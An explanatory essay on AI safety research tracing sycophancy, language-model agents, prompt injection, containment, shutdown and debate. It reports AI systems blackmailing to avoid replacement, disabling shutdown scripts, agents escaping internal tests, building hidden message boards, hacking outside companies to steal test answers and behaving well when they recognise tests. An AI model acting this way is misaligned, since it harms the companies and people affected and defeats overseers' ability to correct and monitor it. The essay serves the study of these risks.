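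In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or a more candid one. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 25% higher on being in the right and about 10% lower on willingness to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies as better and were more willing to use it again. The experiment measured intentions rather than what people later did, but it suggests that companies have a commercial reason to tolerate flattery even if old preference data barely rewards it.

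The stakes are higher for people in distress. Nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 reported using a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (November 2026). *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports a study in which almost half of severely distressed adults who use generative AI turned to it for help. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) describes research which found that chatbots recognise distress well but frequently fail to direct people to help.

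*She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who confided suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend, and later died. One case can't establish what would have happened without the chatbot, but it shows that a private conversation can continue without the knowledge of anyone able to help, a failure that tests of single replies can miss. An August 2026 review of 119 papers, summarised in SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026), catalogued 22 types of mental health harm but found it unclear how common they are.

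### The model as a simulator

Chatbots can also be understood through their original training, which is to predict human text. A novel may contain both liars and saints, so a program that predicts novels well must be able to write lines for both. In 2022, the pseudonymous writer janus popularised the view that a language model is a *simulator* and that the helpful assistant is one of many characters it can produce. If so, it may be a mistake to ask what the model wants, rather than what a particular character wants.

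Askell and colleagues had already found some evidence for this. They placed 14 invented conversations with a helpful assistant before each request to a language model. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request or resisting manipulation, yet the model often avoided harmful behaviour. Presumably, it wrote what such an assistant would probably say. On this view, GPT-3's reply about suicide required only a prompt that made such a reply likely, not a hostile goal.

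However, Askell and colleagues worried that a model imitating an honest expert might falsely imply that it could, for example, book a flight. It might also never do better than the people whose writing it had learned from.

If a chatbot is mainly a predictor, it raises some of the same questions as an oracle, including whether its answers change what it predicts. Training on a fixed collection of text avoids the most direct form of this problem. But as Kenton and colleagues noted, people post models' outputs online, and developers may include them in the next model's training data. That model could then become more confident in its predecessors' mistakes.

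Another old question is what people can safely ask a powerful predictor. Suppose someone prompts it for a 2040 research paper on building safe agents. An accurate prediction depends on who will be writing such papers in 2040. If the most likely author is a deceptive AI, the predictor might write what that AI would write, even though the predictor itself has no goal of deceiving anyone.

The simulator view describes a newly trained language model better than a finished chatbot. In the formula for learning from human feedback, lowering β lets the chatbot move further from the original predictor and makes it more like an agent that pursues reward. Developers now use much more reinforcement learning than they did in 2021, so a finished chatbot may have tendencies that persist across the characters it plays. Askell and colleagues had already warned that methods based on prompts might not carry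 over to models trained in other ways.

### Common sense and literal-minded machines

In older stories about AI, a machine often follows an instruction too literally, with disastrous results. In the 2023 discussion *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, the commenter who recalled the talk about filling a cauldron argued that chatbots had provided a test of this idea. If it were hard to give any generally intelligent system a common-sense goal, GPT-4 should already have been making foolish mistakes by taking requests too literally, but it mostly wasn't. The commenter also expected that, with small technical advances, a robot controlled by a similar model could fill a cauldron without flooding the room, and would stop if asked.

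Another participant argued that a machine that floods the room has misunderstood the request, because people who say "fill the cauldron" want a reasonably full cauldron, not the greatest possible certainty that it is full.

The usual reply is that understanding an instruction differs from being motivated to follow it. A confidence trickster may understand a victim's wishes without intending to fulfil them. Many theorists who worried about advanced AI expected it to understand people but feared that it would pursue some other goal. Kenton and colleagues draw a related distinction between an AI trying to do what a person wants and being competent enough to succeed. They add that asking the AI about its intentions wouldn't establish what they are, because nobody would know whether to trust the answer.

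The 2023 argument is strong evidence against the specific prediction that programmers would have to spell out every common-sense condition by hand. It is weak evidence about motivation, because a chatbot might follow ordinary requests for many reasons and usually has little to gain by doing otherwise. Sycophancy is a better test, since agreeing with the user may get a higher rating than telling the truth. A model that gives the right answer and then drops it when the user objects evidently had some grasp of it. The model may simply have been unsure, so this doesn't prove that it had a competing motive, but it does show that understanding alone isn't enough to make a model stick to the right answer.

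Even when a chatbot doesn't take requests too literally, training can reinforce what the reward measures rather than what its designers intended. The summarising models understood their articles well enough to skip irrelevant openings, but they learned to copy sentences because the people who judged the summaries rated copying well. In the old stories the danger came from a badly worded request, but with chatbots much of it comes from the reward, which most users never see.

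## The picture of language models that act, alone and in large teams

A chatbot's reply has no effect until somebody reads it. In a language-model agent, a program carries out the instructions in the model's reply, then returns the results to the model and prompts it for the next step. Oracle researchers had worried that an oracle's owners would do the same by hand.

### How the loop works

An agent consists of a language model, some tools, a memory and an environment, which is whatever the tools can reach. An agent that manages a hospital's drug orders would work like this:

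1. Software gives the model its instructions and a list of tools, such as a web search, the stock ledger and an order form.
2. The model generates text. If part of the text is in the right format, the software treats it as a command, for example to look up the price of an antibiotic.
3. The software runs the command and adds the result to a running record.
4. The model reads the longer record and generates the next command. The loop continues until the model reports that it has finished or reaches a limit on time or money.

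The record is the agent's short-term memory. Many agents also save notes to files that they can open weeks later.

This design explains why prompt injection is hard to prevent. The pharmacist's instructions and a supplier's web page both enter the record as text, so the model has to infer which text to obey. An attacker who hides a command in the page needs the model to make only one mistake. In a public competition in 2025, entrants found over 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 commercial AI systems.

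The damage a hijacked agent can do depends largely on its permissions. Users of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became very popular in early 2026, can run it on their own computers with all of their permissions, and anyone who hijacks the agent gets the same access. Agents can also exceed their permissions without an attacker's help. The Center for AI Safety describes a case in which a user asked an OpenClaw agent to book a gym class, and the agent hacked into the gym's administrative system and interfered with the waiting list.

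Mistakes accumulate over long unsupervised runs. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it has about a 90% chance of finishing a 10-step job without a mistake, but only a 37% chance for a 100-step job. Real agents do better when they notice and correct their own mistakes, though they can't correct a payment that has already gone through. Having a person approve every step is not much of a solution. Anthropic and the search company Perplexity have both told US standards officials that people who see many approval requests start accepting them without scrutiny.

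Agents can also affect one another. If a forecasting agent makes a mistake, a purchasing agent may treat it as an ordinary instruction and place an order based on it. A command hidden in a web page can spread in the same way, from the agent that read the page to others that never saw it.

### Blackmail in a simulated company

In June 2025 Anthropic tested whether agents would deliberately harm the companies they worked for. It put 16 models from several developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, into simulated businesses. According to VentureBeat, the models had access to company email and could act on their own.

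*Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) describes the best-known scenario, in which a model could learn from emails that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In other scenarios, models helped with corporate espionage. In the most extreme scenario, most models were willing to cancel an emergency alert and let an executive die.

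The study differed from earlier work on refusals because nobody had asked the models to do any of this. A model trained to turn down harmful requests had received none, and it arrived at blackmail as a means of achieving something else.

The percentages are a poor guide to ordinary use. Anthropic designed the scenarios so that the models had to choose between failure and harm, and it called the lethal scenario "extremely contrived". A real workplace would usually offer other options, such as raising the matter with a manager. Models from different developers behaved similarly, which Anthropic's researchers took as a sign of a general risk rather than one company's mistake. That is reasonable, but the 16 results are not independent evidence, since developers train their models in similar ways and every model faced the same few scenarios.

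Results from later models were harder to interpret. According to Anthropic's safety report on Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the model often remarked during these scenarios that it was in a test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 had. Anthropic suspected that Haiku 4.5 also recognised the test when it didn't mention it, and decided not to publish the full results. Apollo Research, which tests models for developers, had the same problem with Claude Opus 4.6 and concluded that its tests could not provide reliable evidence of how well aligned the model was.

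A low measured rate of blackmail can therefore mean either that the model rarely resorts to blackmail or that it recognises most tests and behaves well in them. If a model recognised 90% of tests and never resorted to blackmail in those, but did so half the time when it believed the situation was real, its measured rate would be only 5%.

Newer models have also misbehaved in less artificial conditions. When the UK AI Security Institute tested agents' hacking ability with internet access switched on, some took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. TechLetters reports that this happened in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. One agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer.

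### The Singapore agendas of 2025 and 2026

More than 100 researchers, officials and company staff met in Singapore in April 2025 to agree on priorities for safety research, and a similar group met in May 2026. Sören Mindermann and Stephen Casper helped lead the writing of the reports from both meetings, so the two are useful to compare.

The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), which Max Tegmark also helped to coordinate, already described developing more powerful agents as a core focus of AI companies. It defined an agent as an AI that plans and carries out many-step tasks with little or no human oversight, a definition repeated word for word in 2026. But it devoted little space specifically to agents. One paragraph covered failures among several interacting systems, using self-driving cars as its example, and another covered ways for websites to verify an agent's identity. Much of the remaining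 discussion of agents concerned future systems that might resist human control.

The 2026 report has separate sections on building safer agents, on how agents interact, and on the institutions and technical infrastructure that agents will need. It also adds a discussion of internal deployment and makes society's ability to withstand AI failures a fourth main area of research, alongside risk assessment, development and control. The largest addition is the companion report on agents. One of its ten principles is about off-switches, which the 2025 report covered in a short paragraph.

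The contributors attribute the change mainly to what had happened in between. Companies released many more agents in 2025 and gave them more autonomy, and incidents followed. In July 2025, for example, an agent deleted a software company's entire codebase. They also give a commercial reason: doubts about reliability and security were discouraging organisations from using agents at all.

Here are the ten principles as they might apply to the hospital's purchasing agent:

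| Principle | What it requires | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Only the access that the current task needs | The agent can order drugs but can't open patient records |
| Traceable identity | A way to tell which agent acted, and for whom | Orders carry the agent's own credentials, not the buyer's |
| Auditability | Records that let people reconstruct what happened | A log of every search and order that nobody can quietly edit |
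| Validated deployment | Tests suited to the agent's autonomy before release | The agent starts with mock orders |
| Adversarial resilience | Resistance to attack, and recovery afterwards | Testers hide commands in a fake supplier's page |
| Multi-agent stability | Limits on failures that spread between agents | One wrong stock figure can't trigger orders at five hospitals |
| Runtime assurance | Checks that the agent still behaves as it did when approved | Staff look for saved notes that have distorted its orders |
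| Interruptibility | People can pause, redirect, stop and reverse it, and it can't interfere | A pharmacist can halt it and cancel pending orders |
| Legibility | Explanations that people can understand | The agent shows why it chose a supplier |
| Human oversight | Human decisions at points chosen according to risk | A pharmacist approves any order above a set value |

Several of these principles come from ordinary computer security, where engineers have developed them over decades. Work on multi-agent stability is much newer, and the contributors acknowledge that its methods are still at an early stage. Responsibility is also divided between developers and the organizations that use their agents. A developer can build an agent that needs few permissions, but a hospital can still give it access it doesn't need, such as the finance director's password.

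The companion report is mostly about agents that malfunction or are hijacked or misused. It explicitly leaves out agents that work as engineered while effectively pursuing the wrong goals, and harm that spreads to people unconnected with the agent. The main report covers loss of control, so the contributors had not forgotten the subject. But practical guidance meant partly to encourage adoption tends to start with the failures that worry customers.

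### When the company is the user

Developers use their most capable models themselves before anyone outside the company can. According to the Singapore contributors, by 2026 these companies were using such models throughout their organizations, including to help develop new models and run safety tests on other AI. A developer in this position has to ensure the safety of models that do part of its own research.

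Refusing dangerous requests from strangers matters less when every user is an employee. The agents' access matters more, because an agent that writes training code could introduce a flaw into the next model, and an agent that checks other agents could overlook the flaw. Nobody has verified the alignment of the AI systems that do this checking.

Outsiders also know very little about internal use. The contributors want public authorities to have secure ways to follow it, and note that even basic measurements are missing. They suggest recording how research effort is divided between people and AI, how often AI systems subvert their instructions, and whether automated safety research is keeping up with automated capabilities research.

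Keeping a model inside the company prevents misuse by the public, but it doesn't make the model itself safe, because the model can still reach the company's networks, code and research. It might even weaken safety work if the company does its most careful testing before public releases.

### A population instead of a single system

Most of the theories in earlier sections assume a single machine, whether an oracle in a box or an agent with a shutdown button. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind criticise this assumption in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). They argue that human-level general intelligence might first appear in a group of agents, none of which has it alone. Each agent would have different skills and tools, and the group would become generally capable by dividing work and exchanging results. They call this possibility "patchwork AGI".

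If they are right, testing models one at a time could miss a dangerous ability that appears when models are connected. One agent might be good at finding information, another at writing software and a third at managing money. All three could pass their tests before someone connects them.

The idea resembles Drexler's bounded services, but Drexler thought that dividing work among limited systems would make AI safer. Tomašev and colleagues worry about what such systems might do together. They propose keeping agents in controlled "sandbox" economies, where designers set the rules for transactions and limit contact with the outside world. Agents would build reputations, and people could audit what they did. Safety research would then draw on economics and the design of institutions as well as machine learning.

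A group of agents can be far more capable than a test of a single member would suggest. Suppose 1,000 agents face the same obstacle, and each, tested alone, has a 1% chance of finding a way past it. If they work separately, about ten will succeed. If they share what they find, all 1,000 will succeed as long as one does, and the chance of that is over 99.99%.

Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, similarly concludes from actual cases that agents that are safe individually are often unsafe as a group. Anderson also warns that copies of a model may misbehave in correlated ways, which would make it harder for agents to keep one another in check. If a company runs 1,000 copies of a model, a situation that leads one to break a rule may well lead the others to break it too, including any copy assigned to watch for rule-breaking.

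### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and software. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* covered the attack together with the discovery that Anthropic's models had also escaped internal testing and hacked outside companies. In the following month's newsletter, the Center for AI Safety gave a fuller account of what had happened at OpenAI:

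- **May:** Researchers running a test of hacking ability fail to give a model a file it needs, and the model tries to ask other models for it. Agents in separate tests start leaving messages for one another and helping one another with the tests. OpenAI does not notice.
- **4 July:** Agents have obtained administrative privileges on internal systems, and their changes cause an outage. OpenAI revokes the privileges, repairs the system, removes the agents' means of communication and continues training.
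- **Days later:** The agents set up another message board. They reach OpenAI's internal networks and then the internet, and attack Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test.
- **August:** OpenAI researchers describe the events at a security conference. The company increases its monitoring of internal agents, slows its research and delays the release of its Astra model.

Two researchers from the evaluation group METR and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Six days is a short time for a case of this size. Thousands of agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

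Other cases soon came to light. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes about 18,000 posts on a German message board by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents were using the site to communicate during a task that involved retrieving information from the web. Clark considers this less severe but still worrying. Meta also found that its models had hacked outside companies. In Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that would require developers to be able to slow, suspend or completely shut down their AI systems.

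The incident combined the two shifts. It began inside a company, during safety tests, so a policy of never releasing the models would not have prevented it. It also involved a population of agents. Tomašev and colleagues had imagined specialists trading services in a market, but OpenAI's agents were working on similar tests and helped one another. Reputations and prices may have little effect on agents that share freely.

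### Alignment failure or security failure

Many safety researchers see the incident mainly as an alignment failure, because the agents tried to do things their developers did not want. Records of the agents' reasoning suggest that some recognised they were going beyond the test and continued anyway. When OpenAI removed their means of communication, the agents built another. Cotra told Axios that they kept coordinating even after finding the answers, which is hard to explain if their only goal was a good score.

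On this view, stronger barriers would delay agents without changing what they attempt. As agents improve, they may also learn to conceal their reasoning, which would remove one of the main ways to discover such plans. This view leads to research on why training produces agents that break rules to succeed, how to prevent that, and how to keep their reasoning honest enough to monitor. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ajeya Cotra*, Cotra discusses what the incident means for training more intelligent systems and says it "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get".

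Many security professionals thought OpenAI had simply neglected basic precautions. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, take a position between the two views, though closer to that of the security professionals. They are computer scientists who argue that AI should be understood as a normal technology rather than a potential superintelligence. They agree that OpenAI's protections were inadequate and say that known methods would have prevented the attack, but they do not think security methods from 30 years ago will be enough for future agents.

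Kapoor and Narayanan therefore want additional money to go mainly to control, meaning ways to limit and monitor what agents do even if their alignment is imperfect. They recommend research on controlling more capable agents, work to turn existing methods into usable tools, and changes within companies so that staff use them. They also want companies to be legally liable for what their agents do. Since they don't accept that a rogue agent is inherently catastrophic, they favour defences against specific dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and military AI.

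Both readings can be true, since one explains why the agents attempted the attack and the other explains why they succeeded. The practical disagreement is about which kind of research would prevent more harm for the same money.

For the next few years, the argument for control seems stronger. A company can restrict an agent's access now, whereas nobody knows how to train an agent that reliably stays within the spirit of its instructions. However, the UK tests show a limit to simple barriers. The testers had given those agents internet access, so the agents did not escape from anything. An agent that needs the internet for its work can't be kept off it, so control depends on monitoring that is fast enough and on how often the agent tries something it shouldn't.

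Kapoor and Narayanan concede that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and paid too little attention to risks that arise before release. They still find some reassurance in the fact that rogue agents became widely known while the agents were far from able to cause serious harm and were bad at covering their tracks. But OpenAI's agents had been exchanging messages for at least a month before the July outage, and the company learned of their administrative privileges through that outage, which more careful agents might not have caused.

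## Which lines of work were dropped and which came back

People who say that a line of safety research "died" or "came back" can mean several things. A line of work has *ended* if the main group behind it stopped. It is *dormant* if hardly anyone publishes new papers on it, *absorbed* if people continue it under another name, and *revived* if new work cites or reuses the old. More than one of these can apply, because one group may stop while others continue.

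This section counts a line of work as revived only if newer work draws on it. Someone who builds a better system for confining an AI in 2026 hasn't revived the oracle debates if every part of the design comes from computer security. Citations are an imperfect test, since researchers take ideas from job to job without always citing anyone. Reuse of a theorem, a measure or a set of tests from the old work is stronger evidence.

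### Agent foundations after MIRI

In December 2020 MIRI announced that a major research project, separate from agent foundations, had "largely failed". According to MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), the project began in 2017 and stayed mostly unpublished. The researchers wanted a new basis for building AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments that trains nearly all modern AI. Soares, by then the executive director, didn't know whether they had carried out the project badly, the problem was too hard or the theory was wrong. The work was also going slowly, and MIRI thought it faced a deadline.

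Work on agent foundations continued alongside this project, and MIRI named two examples as its most interesting public research of the year. Scott Garrabrant's *Cartesian frames* treat the division between agent and environment as one of several ways to describe a situation, whereas in standard theory the two are given and exchange signals through a fixed channel. Vanessa Kosoy's *infra-Bayesianism*, developed with Alex Appel, deals with agents whose list of possible worlds may leave out the real one.

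In a simple version of Kosoy's approach, the agent considers a range of probabilities and picks the action with the best worst-case expected result. Suppose the hospital's antibiotic planner counts each missing pack as a cost of 4. If the chance of needing 150 packs is exactly 0.2, ordering 100 has an expected cost of 140 and ordering 150 has an expected cost of 150, so the planner orders 100. If the chance could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.4, ordering 100 could have an expected cost as high as 180, so the planner orders 150.

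MIRI began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and moved into communications and governance in 2023. It said that alignment research, its own and the field's, had gone far too slowly to prevent disaster, and that governments needed to suspend frontier AI research. A lack of money doesn't seem to have caused the change. MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, and in 2024 it expected to end the year with $16 million, enough for just over two years. If anything, the change made its funding less certain, because it didn't know whether donors who had paid for research would also pay for advocacy.

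The Agent Foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI wrote that Soares and Yudkowsky had grown more pessimistic about getting significant results from such work in the time available. Its leaders considered giving the team a new focus, or hosting it as an independent group with its own funds, before deciding to part ways. Abram Demski was still looking for funding that August (*Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, 2024).

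When MIRI announced that it would stop supporting its agent foundations team, one reader asked why an organisation that wanted a pause in AI development wouldn't fund the research that people would need to do during the pause. A MIRI employee replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and thought it was good on balance that the team existed, but that its leaders had too little hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it. Another reader had drafted an open letter against the decision, arguing that this research should be ready for a time when AI could help with it. After talking to the team, the reader decided that its members would be better off in an organisation that believed in their work.

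Some of the work continued elsewhere. ALTER (2024), a research organisation in Israel, reported that its American sister project had hired Appel to work on Kosoy's branch of the theory. In June 2026 Sequent, a new nonprofit, observed that alignment still had no large organisation focused on theory, although smaller ones such as ARC and Simplex were growing. Sequent intends to automate much of its research, and argues that theory makes this easier because proofs are better than experiments for deciding which automated work to pursue. The unsent letter made a similar argument, which AI's progress in mathematics has since strengthened. But Sequent's launch is better evidence of renewed interest in theory than of a return to MIRI's particular problems, since its researchers come from the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a group that studies how neural networks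 learn.

### Side effects and safe exploration

Impact penalties and safe exploration became marginal subjects for people who worked on chatbots, though nobody announced the end of research on impact penalties. Turner and colleagues published their SafeLife results in 2020, and by March 2021 Kenton and colleagues had written that they couldn't see how to measure the side effects of a conversation. Safe exploration became less urgent because a language model learns first from stored text, and nothing breaks if it tries out a bad reply in later training. Engineers kept studying safe exploration for robots.

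Agents that use software can break things, so both problems returned. Companies have mostly responded to side effects by restricting what an agent can reach. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI's measures in August 2026 included tighter network limits, fewer standing privileges and the removal of shared services that might be vulnerable. These measures address a similar worry to an impact penalty, but they withhold powers from an agent rather than discouraging it from gaining them. Least privilege was a rule of computer security long before anyone proposed an impact penalty, so companies didn't need to borrow the idea from safety research or reinvent it.

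Permissions don't do everything the penalty was supposed to do, because the same permission can cover both minor and serious actions. If the hospital's purchasing agent is allowed to cancel orders, it can cancel a duplicate delivery or the only contract with the sole maker of an antibiotic. A well-designed penalty would treat the second as far more serious because it removes so many of the hospital's later options. Grading actions by how easily people can reverse them comes closer to what the penalty was meant to do, but somebody has to do the grading, and an action that seems reversible may be hard to undo in practice.

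Some researchers have reused the old methods more directly. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* builds on the side-effect penalty, and other work from 2026 tests language models on the 2017 gridworlds. This counts as a small revival by the strict definition. OpenAI lists four layers of protection for its frontier models, and none of them is a side-effect penalty, although the company's alignment training could conceivably include one.

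Safe exploration came back because developers began training language models by trial and error on tasks that involve software. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training used a gap in network filtering to send questions to a chatbot outside the company. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first question got through, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should have stopped automatically but didn't. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert, and OpenAI said it wouldn't resume training that model.

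In 2016, Amodei and colleagues would have called this a failure of safe exploration, since a system that was still learning tried something in the real world that its designers hadn't intended to allow. They suggested letting such systems practise in simulation. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published that October, takes much the same approach by moving frontier training into offline environments.

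They had also suggested that a system ask a person before each risky action, but worried that the requests would come too often. OpenAI now partly addresses this problem with Auto-Review, a feature that picks out operations that might be dangerous and refers those back to the user. Employees generally have to use it when they work with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). These resemblances are weak evidence that OpenAI used the earlier research, because anyone who has to let a learner make mistakes would probably think of a practice area and a supervisor. The more distinctive techniques in that literature, such as letting a drone experiment only where another controller can rescue it, have no obvious counterpart in OpenAI's account.

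### Containment without the oracle

The people who first worried about superintelligence distrusted containment. Yudkowsky's AI-box experiments had made human gatekeepers look unreliable, and Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom recommended physical barriers only as one defence among several. By 2017 Armstrong and O'Rorke had set the subject aside by assuming a perfect box.

The subject returned to safety research as part of "AI control". In December 2023, Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues at Redwood Research asked whether a company could safely use a model that was trying to sabotage the company's work. In one of their methods, a weaker, trusted model read the stronger model's code and scored each piece for suspiciousness, so that people could spend their limited time on the most suspicious pieces. Unlike the oracle researchers, they could test their methods by telling a model to hide flaws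 in code and counting how many went undetected.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face then gave OpenAI an urgent practical reason to improve its barriers. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models were running with reduced safeguards so that testers could measure their full hacking ability. Containing them therefore relied more on isolation, which failed partly because of an internal service that supplied software packages to the tests. The agents' message board was a set of files on this service, which also gave them a route to the internet. Computer scientists had known about this kind of weakness since at least 1973, when Butler Lampson described how a confined program could leak information through files and other shared resources.

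OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November 2026, makes containment the main safeguard during research. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI doesn't think anyone can yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm. OpenAI therefore uses three barriers. A sandbox limits the model's permissions, a virtual machine separates its work from the underlying computer, and network and cloud boundaries cut the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI also monitors all use of its frontier models at this stage and automatically stops a job if it detects that a model has reached the internet.

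OpenAI gives three reasons for being stricter during research than after release. The models haven't finished their safety training. Researchers sometimes run them on a far larger scale than customers do, as when OpenAI used 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the flow of fluids. And training involves huge numbers of actions that no person looks at individually. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had also proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run.

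OpenAI uses teams of its strongest models to look for holes in these barriers. The results it published in October cover escapes from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and communication between isolated tasks. This is a much tougher test than a role-play with a volunteer gatekeeper, but it can reveal only the holes that today's models can find, and the barriers also need to contain the next model.

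Yudkowsky's games tested only persuasion, but OpenAI's agents got out through technical weaknesses, without having to persuade anyone. The old concern about persuasion may still prove right for other systems, but it drew attention away from technical escapes, which happened first.

OpenAI also keeps a model in the box only until it passes a safety review, whereas an oracle would stay inside permanently and do its useful work there. After the review, employees can use the model with access to the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. The company calls this a major change in risk, and from then on it depends more on alignment, filters and monitoring. So containment reduces risk while a company decides whether to trust a model, but it can do little if that decision turns out to be wrong.

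The Oxford paper's general advice has held up well, since OpenAI too uses barriers everywhere without relying on them alone. But layered defences are also standard in computer security, as are the sandboxes and virtual machines. The special oracle designs have no clear role in this system, because a counterfactual oracle, or one with a short list of permitted answers, would be useless for writing software. The goal of containment therefore survived, but most of the methods came from computer security.

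### The shutdown button becomes a test

Soares and colleagues described the shutdown problem in 2015, when no machine could plausibly resist being turned off. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested language models for such resistance. It gave them easy mathematics problems and warned them partway through that their computer was about to shut down. Several models sometimes disabled the shutdown script to finish the problems, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Under some conditions the rate reached 97%.

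The results depended heavily on wording, and people disagreed about what they meant. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined Palisade's setup and found that the models stopped resisting when told clearly that allowing shutdown took priority over finishing the task. On their reading, the models had conflicting instructions and guessed wrongly about which mattered more. That makes the experiment poor evidence of a drive for self-preservation. It is still worrying for anyone who runs agents, because ordinary instructions often contain unnoticed conflicts, and an agent that puts the task first will sometimes resist a person trying to stop it.

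These tests used the earlier theory's prediction that an agent will resist shutdown if shutdown interferes with its task, but they did not use the mathematics. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has used more of that theory. Thornley starts from the difficulty Soares and colleagues identified, that an agent will usually value being shut down either too much or too little, and proposes training agents that have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent prefers doing more work to doing less, whether shutdown comes at noon or never comes, but has no preference about when it comes.

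In the earlier example, an agent could give up 1 of its 10 units of work to make a press of the button less likely. An ordinary maximiser may do this because it gets more chances to finish. Thornley's agent compares two outcomes only if the button is pressed in both or in neither. If nobody presses the button, it has 9 units instead of 10, and if somebody does, it has gained nothing, so it does not interfere with the button. In 2024 Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents in gridworlds to behave roughly this way, so this line of work reused both the old theory and the old kind of test. Those agents were far simpler than a language model, so the result is only weak evidence about whether the training would work on one.

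Companies have instead tried to make shutdown work regardless of the agent's preferences. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that the company uses to stop research models. It halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system works on the machines that run the model, so researchers don't each have to build a stop function into their own programs. According to 日本時事新聞, the delay occurs because those machines check whether a job still has permission to run and briefly store the result.

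The 35 seconds are a big improvement on the two and a half hours in September, but the September figure starts at the alert and the new one starts at the decision to stop. The new figure leaves out the time a monitor needs to notice a problem and the time a person needs to decide to stop. An automatic stop removes the wait for a person's decision only when the monitor recognises the problem.

The system also stops models if Control Room itself fails. This happens to address one of the difficulties Soares and colleagues found in 2015, that an agent indifferent to its off switch has no reason to repair a broken one. At OpenAI a broken switch should stop the model, so an agent that wanted to keep running would gain nothing by disabling it. It would have to forge the permission to run, which is a harder attack but one familiar to computer security experts.

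Politicians have taken up the same idea. Lieu and Moran's AI Kill Switch Act would let the US secretary of homeland security order a shutdown. Senator John Kennedy's rival bill would leave control of the switch to the companies. Senator Rand Paul blocked Kennedy's bill in September 2026. That month, California's governor signed an order telling officials to advance a kill switch for frontier models and check regularly that it works. Stan notes that large models run in data centres around the world, that engineers design these centres to avoid any single point of failure, and that a developer may not control all of them.

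This attention has gone mainly to switches, and there is still little research on agents that willingly accept correction. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists six agendas that could help with corrigibility and 24 that address the difficulty of specifying human values.

### Debate, which nobody dropped

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed that people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves by having two of them debate. Each system tries to convince a human judge and points out flaws in the other's case. Suppose one system advises the hospital to switch to a supplier with a 400-page contract, and the other replies that page 212 lets the supplier double its prices in a shortage. The judge can check that page instead of reading the whole contract. The method depends on the hope that lies are harder to defend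 than to expose.

Irving and colleagues supported this with an argument from complexity theory. A judge working alone can settle questions whose answers come with a proof short enough to check, a class called NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge could settle any question in PSPACE, a class that computer scientists believe is much larger. In chess, for example, nobody can examine every line of play, but two perfect players show who wins by playing a single game. In a small experiment, the judge was a program that saw only 6 pixels of a handwritten digit. It named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% of the time when two debaters chose them to support rival answers.

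Work on debate then continued without a break as the form of AI changed. At MIRI in 2020, Evan Hubinger developed two alternative versions of it, which MIRI reported in the same update in which it gave up on the 2017 project. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate with chatbots that argued about a story the judges couldn't read. Human judges answered 88% of questions correctly after a debate, compared with 60% without one. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists debate and Scientist AI among existing approaches that aim at honest AI. It points out that people could ask an honest system whether a proposed course of action might do harm, which would be as useful for checking an agent as for checking an answer.

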